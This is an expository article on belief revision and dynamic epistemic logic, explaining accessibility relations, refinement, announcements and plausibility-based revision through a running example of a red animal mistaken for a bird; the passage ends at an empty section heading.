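# Belief Revision and the Updating of Accessibility Relations

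## Possible worlds, accessibility relations and belief

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change her beliefs when she gets new evidence, especially evidence that contradicts something she already believes. Epistemic logic, a neighbouring field, models knowledge and belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An accessibility relation links each possible world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. When she learns something, the relation changes. Often she only has to rule out some worlds that she had considered possible. But if the evidence contradicts one of her beliefs, she had already ruled out every world that fits it, so she has to let some of those worlds back in.

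Epistemic logic and belief revision developed separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundation for the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge and belief in a 1962 book. Belief revision became a distinct subject only in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it to programmers who needed procedures for changing databases, and to philosophers, notably Isaac Levi, who asked in the 1970s what rational change of belief requires. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the model now called AGM, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to it from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from studying conditional sentences. Their model uses sets of sentences rather than accessibility relations between worlds, but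 the two approaches fit together closely.

### The strange animal

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl devised an example that can illustrate most of the subject. As Booth and Meyer (2011) retell it in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, someone meets a strange animal that appears to be a bird, so she believes it is one. It comes closer, and she sees that it is red. Then a bird expert examines it and tells her that it is not a bird. Darwiche and Pearl used the story to ask whether she should still believe that the animal is red, a question about repeated revision. Only the opening matters for now, when she believes that the animal is a bird and has no view on its colour.

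Two yes-or-no questions, whether it is a bird and whether it is red, give four possible worlds.

| World | Bird? | Red? | Worlds accessible from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | yes | w1, w2 |
| w4 | no | no | w1, w2 |

The middle columns give the valuation V, a function that assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds where it is true. Here V(bird) = {w1, w2} and V(red) = {w1, w3}. The last column gives the accessibility relation R, a set of ordered pairs of worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R when the agent, at w, considers v possible. Logicians draw each pair as an arrow from w to v, and write R(w) for the set of worlds that the arrows from w reach, called the accessible worlds at w. In the example, R(w) is {w1, w2} for every world w, so there are eight arrows out of a possible sixteen.

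The arrows of R from w3 and w4 represent what the agent believes in those worlds. The animal there is not a bird, but it looks like one, so she has the same beliefs as she would if it were. If w3 is the actual world, the animal is a red mammal and she is mistaken, which the model should allow for.

What she believes follows from one clause, which van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) state in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* for knowledge and belief alike. Write B(p) for "the agent believes that p". Then

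B(p) is true at w if and only if p is true at every world in R(w).

At the actual world, w3, B(bird) is true because "bird" is true at both w1 and w2. That "bird" is false at w3 itself doesn't affect this. B(red) is false because "red" is false at w2, and B(not red) is false because "red" is true at w1. In this model, having no view on whether the animal is red means having neither belief.

Evaluating a sentence about her own beliefs takes one more step. To check whether she believes at w3 that she has no view on the colour, we apply the clause and look at what she believes at w1 and w2, the worlds accessible from w3. The worlds accessible from w1 are w1 and w2, and the colour differs between them, so at w1 she has no view. The same holds at w2. So at w3 she believes, correctly, that she has no view.

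Each world fixes what each agent believes as well as the facts, so two worlds can agree on every basic sentence and still differ in what someone believes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is late for an interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a mutual friend to warn her. In two worlds of their model the same people are late, but Alice knows about Bob's delay in only one of them. Four worlds are enough for the animal example because it has one agent, whose beliefs are the same in every world.

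### Conditions on the relation

So far, R can be any relation between worlds. Logicians usually impose conditions on it, and each condition makes some general principle about belief true at every world of every model that meets it.

| Condition | Demand on the arrows | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | at least one arrow leaves every world | if B(p), then not B(not p) |
| Transitive | if w has an arrow to v and v has one to u, then w has one to u | if B(p), then B(B(p)) |
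| Euclidean | if w has arrows to v and to u, then v has one to u | if not B(p), then B(not B(p)) |
| Reflexive | every world has an arrow to itself | if B(p), then p |

Seriality keeps beliefs consistent. If no world were accessible from w, every sentence would be vacuously true at all accessible worlds, so the agent at w would believe both that the animal is a bird and that it is not.

If the accessibility relation is transitive, the agent believes that she has the beliefs she has. Suppose B(p) holds at w, v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so p is true at u. Since u was any world accessible from v, B(p) holds at v, and since v was any world accessible from w, B(B(p)) holds at w. Without transitivity, the agent can have a belief without believing that she has it. If we add an arrow from w2 to w3 in the example, she still believes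 at w1 that the animal is a bird. But w2 is one of the worlds she considers possible at w1, and at w2 she now considers w3 possible and so does not believe that the animal is a bird. So at w1 she does not believe that she believes it is a bird.

Similarly, the Euclidean condition ensures that when she lacks a belief, she believes that she lacks it. Suppose we remove the arrow from w2 to w1, so that at w2 she is sure the animal is not red. At w1 she still has no view on the colour, but she does have one at w2, which is accessible from w1. So at w1 she does not believe that she has no view.

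Epistemic logicians still dispute the principle that people know what they know, and one reason for doubt is that it requires people to have attitudes about their own attitudes. There is, however, a good technical reason to accept both transitivity and the Euclidean condition. If w has an arrow to v, transitivity makes R(v) a subset of R(w), and the Euclidean condition makes R(w) a subset of R(v), so the two sets are equal. The agent therefore has the same accessible worlds at every world she considers possible, and a single set of worlds represents her whole outlook. This is why work on a single agent can often use a set instead of arrows.

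Reflexivity is different because it concerns whether her beliefs match the facts. The example violates it at w3 and w4, the two worlds where the animal is not a bird. If we add the missing arrow from w3 to itself, she no longer believes at w3 that the animal is a bird. When the accessibility relation is reflexive, nobody believes anything false. This condition suits knowledge, since what someone knows has to be true, but not belief.

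Two logics are therefore standard. KD45 requires R to be serial, transitive and Euclidean. D, 4 and 5 label these three conditions respectively, and K labels the basic logic without them. S5 requires R to be reflexive, symmetric (if R links w to v, it also links v to w) and transitive. Reflexivity and the Euclidean condition together guarantee symmetry and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives KD45 as the common logic of belief and S5 as the common logic of knowledge. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, some writers on belief use K45, which leaves out seriality.

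The example satisfies KD45. An S5 counterpart has an observer who can always tell a bird from anything else but sees no colours. Her accessible worlds at w1 and w2 are w1 and w2, as before. Her accessible worlds at w3 and w4 are w3 and w4. The relation splits the worlds into two cells, and she cannot tell apart the worlds within a cell. The knower and the believer therefore differ only in which worlds are accessible from the two non-bird worlds, and their outlooks are identical when the animal is a bird.

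The Euclidean condition makes every accessible world accessible from itself (take v and u in the table to be the same world). So at each world a KD45 agent considers possible, whatever she believes there is true there. She can be wrong, as she is about the animal, but she is certain, of any particular belief, that it is not mistaken. Revision therefore has to begin with outside evidence, because the relation contains no doubt about her beliefs that could prompt it.

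### Accessible worlds, belief sets and epistemic states

The AGM model represents the agent by her belief set K, which contains every sentence she believes. K is closed under logical consequence, so it also contains whatever follows from its members. If we set aside her beliefs about her own beliefs for now, K in the example contains exactly the sentences true at both w1 and w2. Up to logical equivalence, there are four: "it is a bird", "it is a bird or it is red", "if it is red, it is a bird", and the tautology, which is true at every world.

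We can also recover R(w) from K by collecting the worlds where every sentence in K is true. With a few basic sentences and one world for each combination of their truth values, the set of accessible worlds R(w) and the set of believed sentences K carry the same information about the animal.

Both forms assume a perfect reasoner. Under the truth clause, the agent believes every logical truth and every consequence of her beliefs, an idealisation known as logical omniscience. Levi made sense of this by reading the belief set as everything she is committed to believing, which is more than she actually has in mind. The list of questions is also an idealisation. If it occurs to her to ask whether the animal can fly, the model needs more than four worlds.

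Suppose the expert tells her, before she has noticed the colour, that the animal is not a bird. Her new accessible worlds have to come from w3 and w4, and there are three ways to choose them. With w3 alone she comes to believe that the animal is red, with w4 alone that it is not, and with both she still has no view. All three outcomes are consistent and respect the evidence. Neither R nor K determines which is right for her, because no arrow reaches w3 or w4 and K is the same in all three cases. Booth and Meyer construct much the same situation with two letters in place of "bird" and "red". Two agents with the same belief set receive the same sentence contradicting their beliefs and end up with opposite views on the second letter.

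Friedman and Halpern illustrate this in *Belief Revision* with an agent who believes two things and then learns that they are not both true. In the animal example, the agent has seen the colour and believes that the animal is a red bird, and a reliable source then tells her only that it is not a red bird. If she trusts her eye for colour more than her eye for species, she should keep "red" and give up "bird". If she trusts her eye for species more, she should keep "bird". Her belief set before the news contains both sentences but no information about which she holds more firmly.

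The extra information is part of her epistemic state, which consists of her beliefs and whatever determines how they would change given new evidence. A common way to represent it is a plausibility ordering, which ranks the worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, and has the accessible worlds as its top level. Friedman and Halpern stress that many rankings can share the same belief set. In the example, an agent who believes only "bird" can have any of three rankings, since w3 can be above, below or level with w4. Once she believes that the animal is a red bird, three worlds remain below the top level, and they can be ranked in thirteen ways.

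Researchers do not agree on what an epistemic state must look like. According to *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022), Darwiche and Pearl left the matter open, assuming only that every epistemic state yields a logically closed set of sentences that the agent finds plausible. Booth and Meyer also treat epistemic states as abstract, but include in them the agent's current strategy for revising. *Belief Revision with General Epistemic States* instead describes Darwiche and Pearl's epistemic state as a belief set and a set of conditional beliefs, such as "if I learned that it is not a bird, I would still think it is red". Friedman and Halpern interpret a proposal by Daniel Lehmann as treating the state as only the sequence of observations the agent has made so far.

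A defender of plain belief sets could reply that the strengths of the agent's beliefs are part of the revision operation instead of part of her state. AGM write K\*p for the result of revising K by p, and the agent's own \* would determine whether she keeps "red" or "bird". Friedman and Halpern accept this for a single revision. But the evidence that changes her beliefs may also change how firmly she holds them, so the \* that was right for the first piece of evidence may be wrong for the second. The theory then has to say how \* itself changes, which K alone does not determine.

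## Refinement: learning by removing possibilities

An agent needs no extra information, such as a ranking of worlds, to update on evidence that fits what she already believes. Suppose she believes that the animal is a bird, and her accessible worlds are w1, where it is a red bird, and w2, where it is a bird of some other colour. When she sees that it is red, she stops considering w2, and only w1 remains accessible. A change that only removes worlds or arrows is a refinement.

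### Deleting worlds and deleting arrows

World deletion goes back to Plaza's *Logics of Public Communications* (1989), which models an honest statement made in a conference room where every agent is present. The agents all trust the statement, so they discard the worlds where it is false. If the statement is p, the new model contains only the worlds where p is true and the arrows between them. The valuation stays the same at these worlds because the statement changes only the agents' information about the facts.

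Gerbrandy and Groeneveld (1996), in *Reasoning about Information Change*, developed an alternative, arrow deletion, which keeps every world and removes only the arrows that point to worlds where p is false. The new relation R' is

R'(w) = the members of R(w) where p is true.

Here is what each operation does in the example when she learns that the animal is red.

| World | Accessible before | After world deletion | After arrow deletion |
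|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (red bird) | w1, w2 | w1 | w1 |
| w2 (bird, not red) | w1, w2 | no longer in the model | w1 |
| w3 (red, not a bird) | w1, w2 | w1 | w1 |
| w4 (neither) | w1, w2 | no longer in the model | w1 |

If w3 is the actual world, she ends up believing that the animal is a red bird whichever operation we use. She is right about the colour but still wrong about the species. The two operations always give the same result at worlds where the evidence is true, because the surviving arrows from such a world lead only to worlds where the evidence is true, and both operations leave the same arrows among those.

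They differ when the evidence is false at the actual world. Suppose the animal is a brown mammal, so w4 is actual, but it looks red in the evening light. World deletion removes w4, so the model no longer has a world at which to evaluate her beliefs. The standard truth clause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, makes every claim about what holds after a false announcement vacuously true. Arrow deletion keeps w4 and leaves her one arrow from it, to w1, so she believes that the animal is a red bird and is wrong on both counts.

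Arrow deletion can therefore turn knowledge into mere belief. If the S5 observer, who cannot tell w1 from w2, is actually in w2 and accepts the false evidence that the animal is red, only w1 remains accessible to her, and she no longer considers the actual world possible. So arrow deletion suits any evidence the agent accepts, while world deletion is for evidence guaranteed to be true.

*Arrow Update Logic* (Kooi and Renne 2011) generalises both operations. An arrow update is a list of specifications, each with a condition on the world where an arrow starts and a condition on the world where it ends. An arrow survives if it meets at least one specification. Learning that the animal is red takes a single specification, which lets an arrow start anywhere but requires it to end at a world where the animal is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*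 shows that this reproduces arrow deletion, and also world deletion if we require the evidence to be true. Arrow updates are more general because the condition on the starting world lets the evidence differ from world to world.

### What counts as a refinement

Sometimes an agent gains information in a way that no deletion from the original model can represent. Suppose that she has glanced at the animal and is not sure whether she has formed a view on its colour. Then she considers two red-bird worlds possible, one where she believes that the animal is red and one where she has no view. The example contains only one red-bird world, w1. We can get the model we want by copying w1 and then removing arrows, but we need to know that the copying changes nothing that matters.

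The test for this is bisimulation. Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2012), in *Refinement Modal Logic*, define it as a way of pairing the worlds of one model, M, with the worlds of another, M', that meets three conditions. Whenever w in M is paired with w' in M':

- atoms: the same basic sentences are true at w and w';
- forth: if w has an arrow to v, then w' has an arrow to some v' that is paired with v;
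- back: if w' has an arrow to v', then w has an arrow to some v that is paired with v'.

Paired worlds in bisimilar models agree on every sentence about the facts and about what the agent believes, including what she believes about her own beliefs. For example, suppose we add a fifth world, w5, which is another red-bird world, and give every world arrows to w1, w2 and w5. If we pair each of the four old worlds with itself, and also pair w1 with w5, all three conditions hold, so the larger model is bisimilar to the original and w5 is redundant.

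We then remove arrows from the larger model. At w5 we keep only the arrow to itself, so she believes there that the animal is red. At w1 and w2 we keep only the arrows to w1 and w2, so she has no view there. At w3 we keep all three arrows, so she is unsure there whether she has a view on the colour, as we wanted.

Formally, a refinement is a pairing that meets the atoms and back conditions but need not meet forth. Every arrow in the new model then traces back to an arrow in the old one, but old arrows may have no counterpart in the new model. World deletion and arrow deletion both qualify if we pair each surviving world with itself, and so does the five-world case. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that we can always obtain a refinement by taking a bisimilar copy of the original model and then removing arrows, so apart from the copying, refinements only remove things. They also show that on finite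 models, refinements cover everything that the usual models of informative events can produce, including events in which one agent learns something privately.

A belief survives every refinement if it can be expressed by a sentence built from basic sentences and their negations using "and", "or" and B, with no negation in front of any B. "She believes that it is a bird" and "she believes that she believes it is a bird" are examples. Suppose that B(q) is such a sentence and was true before the change. By the back condition, any world v' that is accessible afterwards is paired with some world v that was accessible before, and q was true at v. If q is a plain fact, it is still true at v', by the atoms condition. If q itself contains B, we repeat the argument one level down. So q is true at every world now accessible, and she still believes it. Plaza had proved this for world deletion.

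A refinement can, however, end ignorance. If she has no view on the colour, she has an arrow to a world where the animal is red and an arrow to a world where it is not, and a refinement can remove either one. If she considers a basic fact possible after a refinement, she already considered it possible before.

Bozzelli and colleagues also prove a converse. If each world has only finitely many arrows and every sentence of the protected kind stays true, the new model is a refinement of the old one. For finite models, then, refining an agent's state is equivalent to preserving these beliefs.

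One odd consequence is that two models can each refine the other without being bisimilar, as *To Be Announced* (2020), a survey of logics about information change, also notes. In Bozzelli and colleagues' example, one model is a chain of two arrows, from a first world to a second to a third. The other adds an arrow from the first world to a fourth, which has no outgoing arrows. No basic sentence is true at any world. Removing the added arrow turns the larger model into the smaller. To go the other way, we copy the second world of the chain and cut the copy's outgoing arrow. The two models agree on all the protected sentences and differ only in what the agent fails to believe.

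### Predicting beliefs after the evidence

We can work out what she will believe after learning something without drawing the new model. We write [!p] q for "if p is true, then q is true once she has learned p". In *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, Van Benthem (2004) derives the law for world deletion as follows.

After she learns p, the worlds accessible from w are the members of R(w) where p is true. She believes q if q is true in the new model at each of them. Now take one of these worlds, v. To say that q is true at v in the new model is the same as saying that [!p] q is true at v in the old one. At the members of R(w) where p is false, [!p] q is true automatically. So we can forget the restriction to worlds where p is true, and simply ask whether [!p] q is true throughout R(w). That is what it means for her to believe [!p] q before she learns anything. Since world deletion requires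 p to be true, the complete law is

[!p] B(q) ↔ (p → B([!p] q)).

If p is true, she will believe q after learning p exactly when she already believes that q would be true once she had learned p. Plaza proved an equivalent law for knowledge, and van Benthem points out that it also holds for belief. For arrow deletion, we can drop the condition that p is true.

When q is a plain fact, learning p does not affect it, and the law becomes simpler:

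[!p] B(q) ↔ (p → B(p → q)).

Suppose w3 is the actual world and we want to know whether she will believe that the animal is a red bird after seeing that it is red. She already believes the conditional "if it is red, it is a red bird", because it is true at w1 and trivially true at w2, where the animal is not red. So she will believe that it is a red bird, which agrees with the table above.

The simpler law fails for sentences about her own beliefs. Before she sees the colour, she believes that she has no view on it, so she also believes the conditional "if it is red, I have no view on its colour". The simpler law therefore implies that she will still believe she has no view after seeing that the animal is red. The complete law correctly implies that she will not. At w1, she does have a view once she has learned that the animal is red, so [!red] (no view) is false there.

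Similar laws cover "and" and "not". Applying the laws repeatedly turns any sentence about what will hold after some evidence into a sentence about how things are now. Van Benthem's slogan for this is "The epistemic/doxastic present already contains the epistemic future". The *Supplement* reports that the rewritten sentence can be exponentially longer than the original. Still, in principle the accessibility relation alone determines how refinement will change an agent's beliefs, although it could not determine which non-bird worlds she should turn to when the expert contradicted her.

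### What survives, and in what order

A refinement can change which general principles hold of her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relation that is reflexive, transitive or Euclidean stays so after world deletion, but a serial relation may stop being serial. The first three conditions only require arrows between worlds that are in the model, and deletion keeps every arrow between the worlds that remain, so any required arrow is still there. Seriality requires every world to have an arrow to some world, and deletion may remove every world that a remaining world's arrows led to.

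Arrow deletion also preserves transitivity and the Euclidean property. Any arrow these properties require ends at the same world as an arrow that survived, so it survives too. Reflexivity fails at every world where the evidence is false, and seriality may fail. Refinements in general need not preserve any of these four properties. In the five-world case, for example, w3 has arrows to w1 and w5 but there is no arrow from w1 to w5, so the relation is not Euclidean.

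The order in which she learns plain facts makes no difference. If she learns p and q in either order, she keeps the members of R(w) where both are true. Van Benthem gives a more general rule for combining any two announcements. Announcing p and then q has the same effect as the single announcement "p is true, and q is true after the announcement of p". For plain facts this is just "p and q". Order can matter when the evidence mentions her own beliefs, because learning something may change whether such a sentence is true.

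Refinement lets her learn more, but it cannot correct a mistake, because it never restores a world she has removed. Suppose she saw the animal in the evening light, came to believe that it was a red bird, and now sees in daylight that it is brown. She should turn to w2, which she considered possible at the start, but w2 is no longer accessible.

### Evidence that the agent cannot identify

So far the same sentence p has removed arrows at every world, so the agent knew which sentence she had learned. But often the evidence depends on how the world is, and the agent cannot tell exactly what evidence she has. The economist John Geanakoplos gives an example in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first appeared in 1989). Suppose that a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists who found the rays would investigate and conclude that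 the ozone was decaying. If there were no rays, it might never occur to the scientists that rays were missing, and they would remain unsure whether the ozone was decaying.

In an analogue of the animal example, the animal is a bird and the observer can see that it is. She notices when it is red, but does not notice when it isn't red. The corresponding arrow update requires arrows from red worlds to end at red worlds, and lets arrows from other worlds end anywhere. At w1 she considers only w1 possible, but at w2 she still considers both w1 and w2 possible.

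This is a refinement because it only removes the arrow from w1 to w2. But the relation no longer partitions the worlds into cells. It is still reflexive and transitive on these two worlds, but not Euclidean, so at w2 she doesn't believe that the animal is red, and she also doesn't believe that she lacks this belief.

A perfect reasoner would notice that she had not seen red and conclude that the animal was not red, as Sherlock Holmes drew a conclusion from the dog that did not bark. Geanakoplos formalizes this correction by keeping, at each world, only the worlds where the agent would have had the same set of accessible worlds. The result is always a partition. He accepts that relations like the observer's involve errors in processing information, but studies them because people do make these errors, and asks which ones do harm.

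In his set-up, each world has a probability. At each world, the agent looks at the accessible worlds, weighs them by their probabilities, and chooses the action with the best expected payoff. She takes her information at face value and does not ask why those worlds are the accessible ones. Geanakoplos compares her average payoff with that of someone who has less information, in the form of a coarser partition, but processes it perfectly. He proves that the extra information never hurts her if her relation meets three conditions:

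- it is reflexive, so that she always considers the actual world possible;
- it is transitive, so that she knows what she knows;
- it is nested, which means that for any two worlds w and v, the sets R(w) and R(v) either have no members in common or one of them contains the other.

He also proves that if any of the three fails, there is some decision in which she does worse than the less informed person.

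The proof that information cannot hurt under these conditions is by induction on the number of worlds. If there are worlds where she learns nothing, the other person must have no information either, so the two can act alike there. The three conditions then split the remaining worlds into two groups, and no arrows lead out of either group. Within each group she faces a smaller problem of the same kind, for which the result already holds.

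The observer who misses the absence of red meets all three conditions. Suppose w1 and w2 are equally likely and someone offers her a bet that wins 1 if the animal is red and loses 2 if it is not. She accepts at w1, where she is certain of winning, and declines at w2, where she would expect to lose 0.5. On average she gains 0.5, the same as if she had noticed the absence of red, whereas someone with no information would decline the bet and gain nothing.

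Now suppose that she notices "bird" and "red" whenever they are true, but never notices when either is false. Geanakoplos describes the same pattern in someone who remembers good reports and disregards bad ones. Suppose also that the four worlds have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and that she is offered a bet that wins 1 if the animal is a red bird and loses 1 otherwise.

| Actual world | Probability | Accessible worlds | What she does | Result |
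|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (red bird) | 0.3 | w1 | bets | wins 1 |
| w2 (bird, not red) | 0.2 | w1, w2 | bets | loses 1 |
| w3 (red, not a bird) | 0.2 | w1, w3 | bets | loses 1 |
| w4 (neither) | 0.3 | all four | declines | 0 |

At both w2 and w3 she thinks the animal is more likely to be a red bird than not, by 0.3 to 0.2. On average she loses 0.1. With no information she would have declined the bet, since her chance of winning is only 0.3, and lost nothing. Her relation is reflexive and transitive but not nested, because the sets of worlds accessible from w2 and w3 share w1 and neither contains the other. Since w1 is accessible from both, she bets at both, but w1 is only likely enough to make up for the losses at one of them.

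She does better if she notices less, provided she notices things in a fixed order. Suppose she always attends to the species first, and notices the colour only if she has seen that the animal is a bird. Then at w3 she notices nothing, considers all four worlds possible, and declines the bet. Her relation is now nested, and she gains 0.1 on average. Geanakoplos similarly explains nesting in terms of memory, where someone who remembers a report also remembers every report earlier on a fixed list.

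Failures of transitivity can be just as harmful. In another of his cases, three worlds a, b and c are equally likely, and the agent considers all three possible unless the actual world is b, in which case she rules out a. A bet loses 2 at a and at b, and wins 3 at c. At a and c, she considers all three worlds possible and declines. At b, she weighs a loss of 2 against a win of 3 and accepts, so she bets only in a world where she loses. Failures of reflexivity give an even simpler example, because an agent who has ruled out the actual world may be certain of winning a bet that she is about to lose.

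Removing possibilities is therefore no guarantee of better decisions, even for an agent who never rules out the truth.

### When the evidence contradicts a belief

The most serious problem for refinement arises with much simpler evidence. Suppose w3 is the actual world, and the expert truthfully tells the agent who believes that the animal is a bird that it is not. All eight arrows in the model lead to w1 or w2, where the animal is a bird, so both world deletion and arrow deletion remove every arrow. At w3 she now has no accessible worlds, so she believes everything. Because refinement never restores an arrow, no later evidence can repair her beliefs. Van Benthem describes the same failure and remarks that she should simply come to believe the truth.

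True evidence cannot cause this collapse in a relation that represents knowledge, because the actual world is accessible from itself and stays accessible when the evidence is true there. For example, the S5 observer at w3 already considered only w3 and w4 possible, and the expert's statement removes neither. The collapse happens to agents who have a false belief and learn the truth about it.

*Some Truths Are Best Left Unsaid*, by Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, shows that a logic of consistent but fallible belief cannot simply require beliefs to stay consistent after every true announcement. Suppose we add that requirement to the usual laws of world deletion, and an agent believes p when p is false. Then "not p" is true, so someone could announce it, and her beliefs would become inconsistent. The requirement rules this out, so everything she believes must be true.

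Some approaches avoid the collapse without adding arrows, but they all keep the evidence from having its effect. Balbiani and colleagues count an announcement as possible only if the resulting model still meets the conditions on the relation. If the relation must be serial, the expert's statement cannot occur in this model. The *Supplement* describes Steiner's approach, in which an agent who believes that p is false keeps all her arrows when she hears p, and otherwise deletes arrows as usual. She ignores the expert, so her beliefs remain consistent and she still believes that the animal is a bird.

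No other refinement can leave her consistently believing that the animal is not a bird. If one did, at least one world would be accessible to her, and the animal would not be a bird there. By the back condition, her arrow to that world would correspond to an arrow she had before the expert spoke, also leading to a world where the animal is not a bird. She had no such arrow, since she believed that it was a bird. To accept what the expert tells her and keep her beliefs consistent, she needs a new arrow, to w3 or to w4.

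## Revision: how new worlds become accessible

An agent who accepts that the animal is not a bird needs an arrow to a world she had ruled out, and the accessibility relation does not determine which one. The standard solution adds a second relation for what the agent knows, which still reaches some worlds that her beliefs exclude. It also adds a plausibility ordering, which determines which of those worlds her revised beliefs allow.

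### Knowledge, belief and plausibility

Van Benthem explains the difference between knowledge and belief with a card game. A player knows that there are 52 cards, but she only has beliefs about who holds which card, and those may change as the game goes on. She could be wrong even about the pack, since someone might have replaced a playing card with something else, but van Benthem thinks this worry does not help explain how information normally flows. Knowledge here means whatever is settled for the purposes of the example, and it is true by assumption.

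Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets built a theory of revision on this distinction in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008). It uses epistemic plausibility models, which van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, define as possible-worlds models with two relations for each agent:

- a knowledge relation, which satisfies S5 and so splits the worlds into cells. We write C(w) for the cell that contains w, which is the set of worlds that her knowledge leaves open there;
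- a plausibility ordering of each cell, which compares any two worlds in the cell, allows ties, and gives every non-empty set of worlds in the cell at least one most plausible member.

The model needs no separate belief relation, because we can derive it:

R(w) = the most plausible members of C(w).

In the animal example, suppose the agent knows nothing for certain about the species or the colour, so C(w) contains all four worlds. She ranks the two bird worlds, w1 and w2, equal first. She thinks few animals other than birds are red, so she puts w4 (neither a bird nor red) next and w3 (red but not a bird) last. Then R(w) is {w1, w2} for every world w, which gives the eight arrows we started with.

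A belief relation derived in this way satisfies KD45. It is serial because every cell has a most plausible member. It is transitive and Euclidean because, if there is an arrow from w to v, the two worlds share a cell and its ordering, so R(v) = R(w).

### The rule for a single revision

When the agent learns a plain fact p, her new accessible worlds are the most plausible ones where p is true:

new R(w) = the most plausible members of C(w) where p is true.

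If the expert says that the animal is not a bird, the candidates are w3 and w4, and the agent ranks w4 higher. From each of the four worlds, the arrows to w1 and w2 disappear and an arrow to w4 appears, so her beliefs stay consistent.

Suppose that w3 is the actual world. She is now right about the species, but she also falsely believes that the animal is not red, though she had no view on its colour before the expert spoke. True evidence can even make her lose a true belief, as van Benthem and Smets show with a three-world model. To apply this to the animal, suppose that w3 is still the actual world, but she ranks w1 first, w4 second, w3 third and w2 last. She correctly believes that the animal is red, but only because she takes it for a red bird. When she learns that it is not a bird, w4 becomes her top-ranked world, and she concludes that the animal is not red.

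Her safe beliefs about plain facts are immune to this. She safely believes a plain fact if it is true at the actual world and at every world she finds at least as plausible. True evidence never excludes the actual world, so the most plausible worlds that remain always rank at least as high as the actual one, and the fact is true at all of them. According to Demey's *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks safe belief is closer to our everyday notion of knowledge than the S5 relation is.

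The revision rule agrees with refinement whenever the evidence p is compatible with what she believes, meaning that p is true at some world in R(w). R(w) is the top level of the cell, so the p-worlds in R(w) rank above all other p-worlds in the cell. The most plausible p-worlds are then the members of R(w) where p is true, which is the same set that arrow deletion gives. If she sees that the animal is red, only w1 remains accessible.

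This argument assumes that she can compare any two worlds in the cell. Van Benthem and Smets note that many authors drop this assumption to allow for worlds that the agent cannot compare. Suppose she ranks w3 below w2 but cannot compare it with w1, and ranks w4 below all the others. No world ranks above w1 or w2, so she still believes that the animal is a bird. Then she sees that it is red, which leaves w1 and w3. Neither ranks above the other, so both are now accessible. She no longer believes that the animal is a bird, although the evidence was compatible with everything she believed. Being unable to compare two worlds is therefore different from ranking them equally.

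### Conditional belief

The ordering determines what she would believe on any piece of evidence that her knowledge leaves open, and we can express this in the language by adding conditional belief. We write B(q | p) for "she believes q, conditional on p":

B(q | p) is true at w if and only if, among the worlds in C(w) where p is true, q is true at all the most plausible ones.

Plain belief is the special case where p is a tautology. In the example, B(not red | not a bird) is true before the expert says anything.

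A conditional belief differs from a belief in an "if ... then" sentence. In the sense of "if" used so far, such a sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Since the animal is a bird at all her accessible worlds, she believes both "if it is not a bird, it is red" and "if it is not a bird, it is not red". Only the conditional belief describes how she would react to the expert.

We cannot define conditional belief using plain belief. The three possible rankings of w3 and w4 give three models with the same accessibility relation and valuation, so every sentence about plain belief has the same truth value in all three. But B(not red | not a bird) is true only when w4 is above w3. We can, however, define knowledge using conditional belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conditional Doxastic Logic* explains, she knows p exactly when she believes a contradiction conditional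 on "not p". This happens only if no world in the cell makes p false.

Conditional belief also repairs the law for predicting her beliefs after world deletion. For plain facts, the earlier law was that she will believe q after learning p if she now believes "if p, then q". Applied to the expert's statement, it implies that she will believe everything. Van Benthem replaces it with

[!p] B(q) ↔ (p → B(q | p)),

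which correctly predicts that she will believe that the animal is not red. To predict what she will believe after a second piece of evidence, we also need to know which conditional beliefs the first one leaves her with. For plain facts, she will believe q conditional on r after learning p if she now believes q conditional on "p and r". So the present state still determines the future one, provided that we count her conditional beliefs as part of it.

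### Hard and soft information

The rule determines which worlds are accessible after the evidence, but not what happens to the others. Van Benthem distinguishes two kinds of information. If a player sees the Ace of Spades on the table, she comes to know that nobody holds it any more. This is hard information, and it deletes the worlds where it is false. If she sees an opponent smile, she may find it more likely that the opponent has a trump card, but she cannot rule out the alternative. This is soft information, which keeps all the worlds and changes only their ordering.

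Radical upgrade is one way to reorder the worlds. It puts every world where the evidence is true above all the others and keeps the old order within each group.

| | Ranking, most plausible first | Accessible worlds | Worlds her knowledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | w1 and w2, then w4, then w3 | w1, w2 | all four |
| After hard information | w4, then w3 | w4 | w3, w4 |
| After soft information | w4, then w3, then w1 and w2 | w4 | all four |

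Her beliefs about the animal are the same either way, but after soft information she can change her mind again. Suppose the expert realises she examined the wrong animal and tells the agent that this one is a bird after all. If the first statement was soft, w1 and w2 become accessible to the agent again. If it was hard, no bird worlds are left and her beliefs collapse, just as they did under refinement.

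Hard information has to be true, like any evidence that deletes worlds. Soft information can be false, since Demey's definition of radical upgrade does not require it to be true. It can also have no effect. If an agent already knows that an animal is a bird, her cell contains no world where it is not, so radical upgrade with that information leaves the ordering unchanged and she keeps her beliefs.

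Radical upgrade is one of many ways to reorder worlds by plausibility. These methods can agree on which worlds are most plausible but rank the rest differently, so they can lead to different beliefs when more evidence arrives.

### Same beliefs, different reactions

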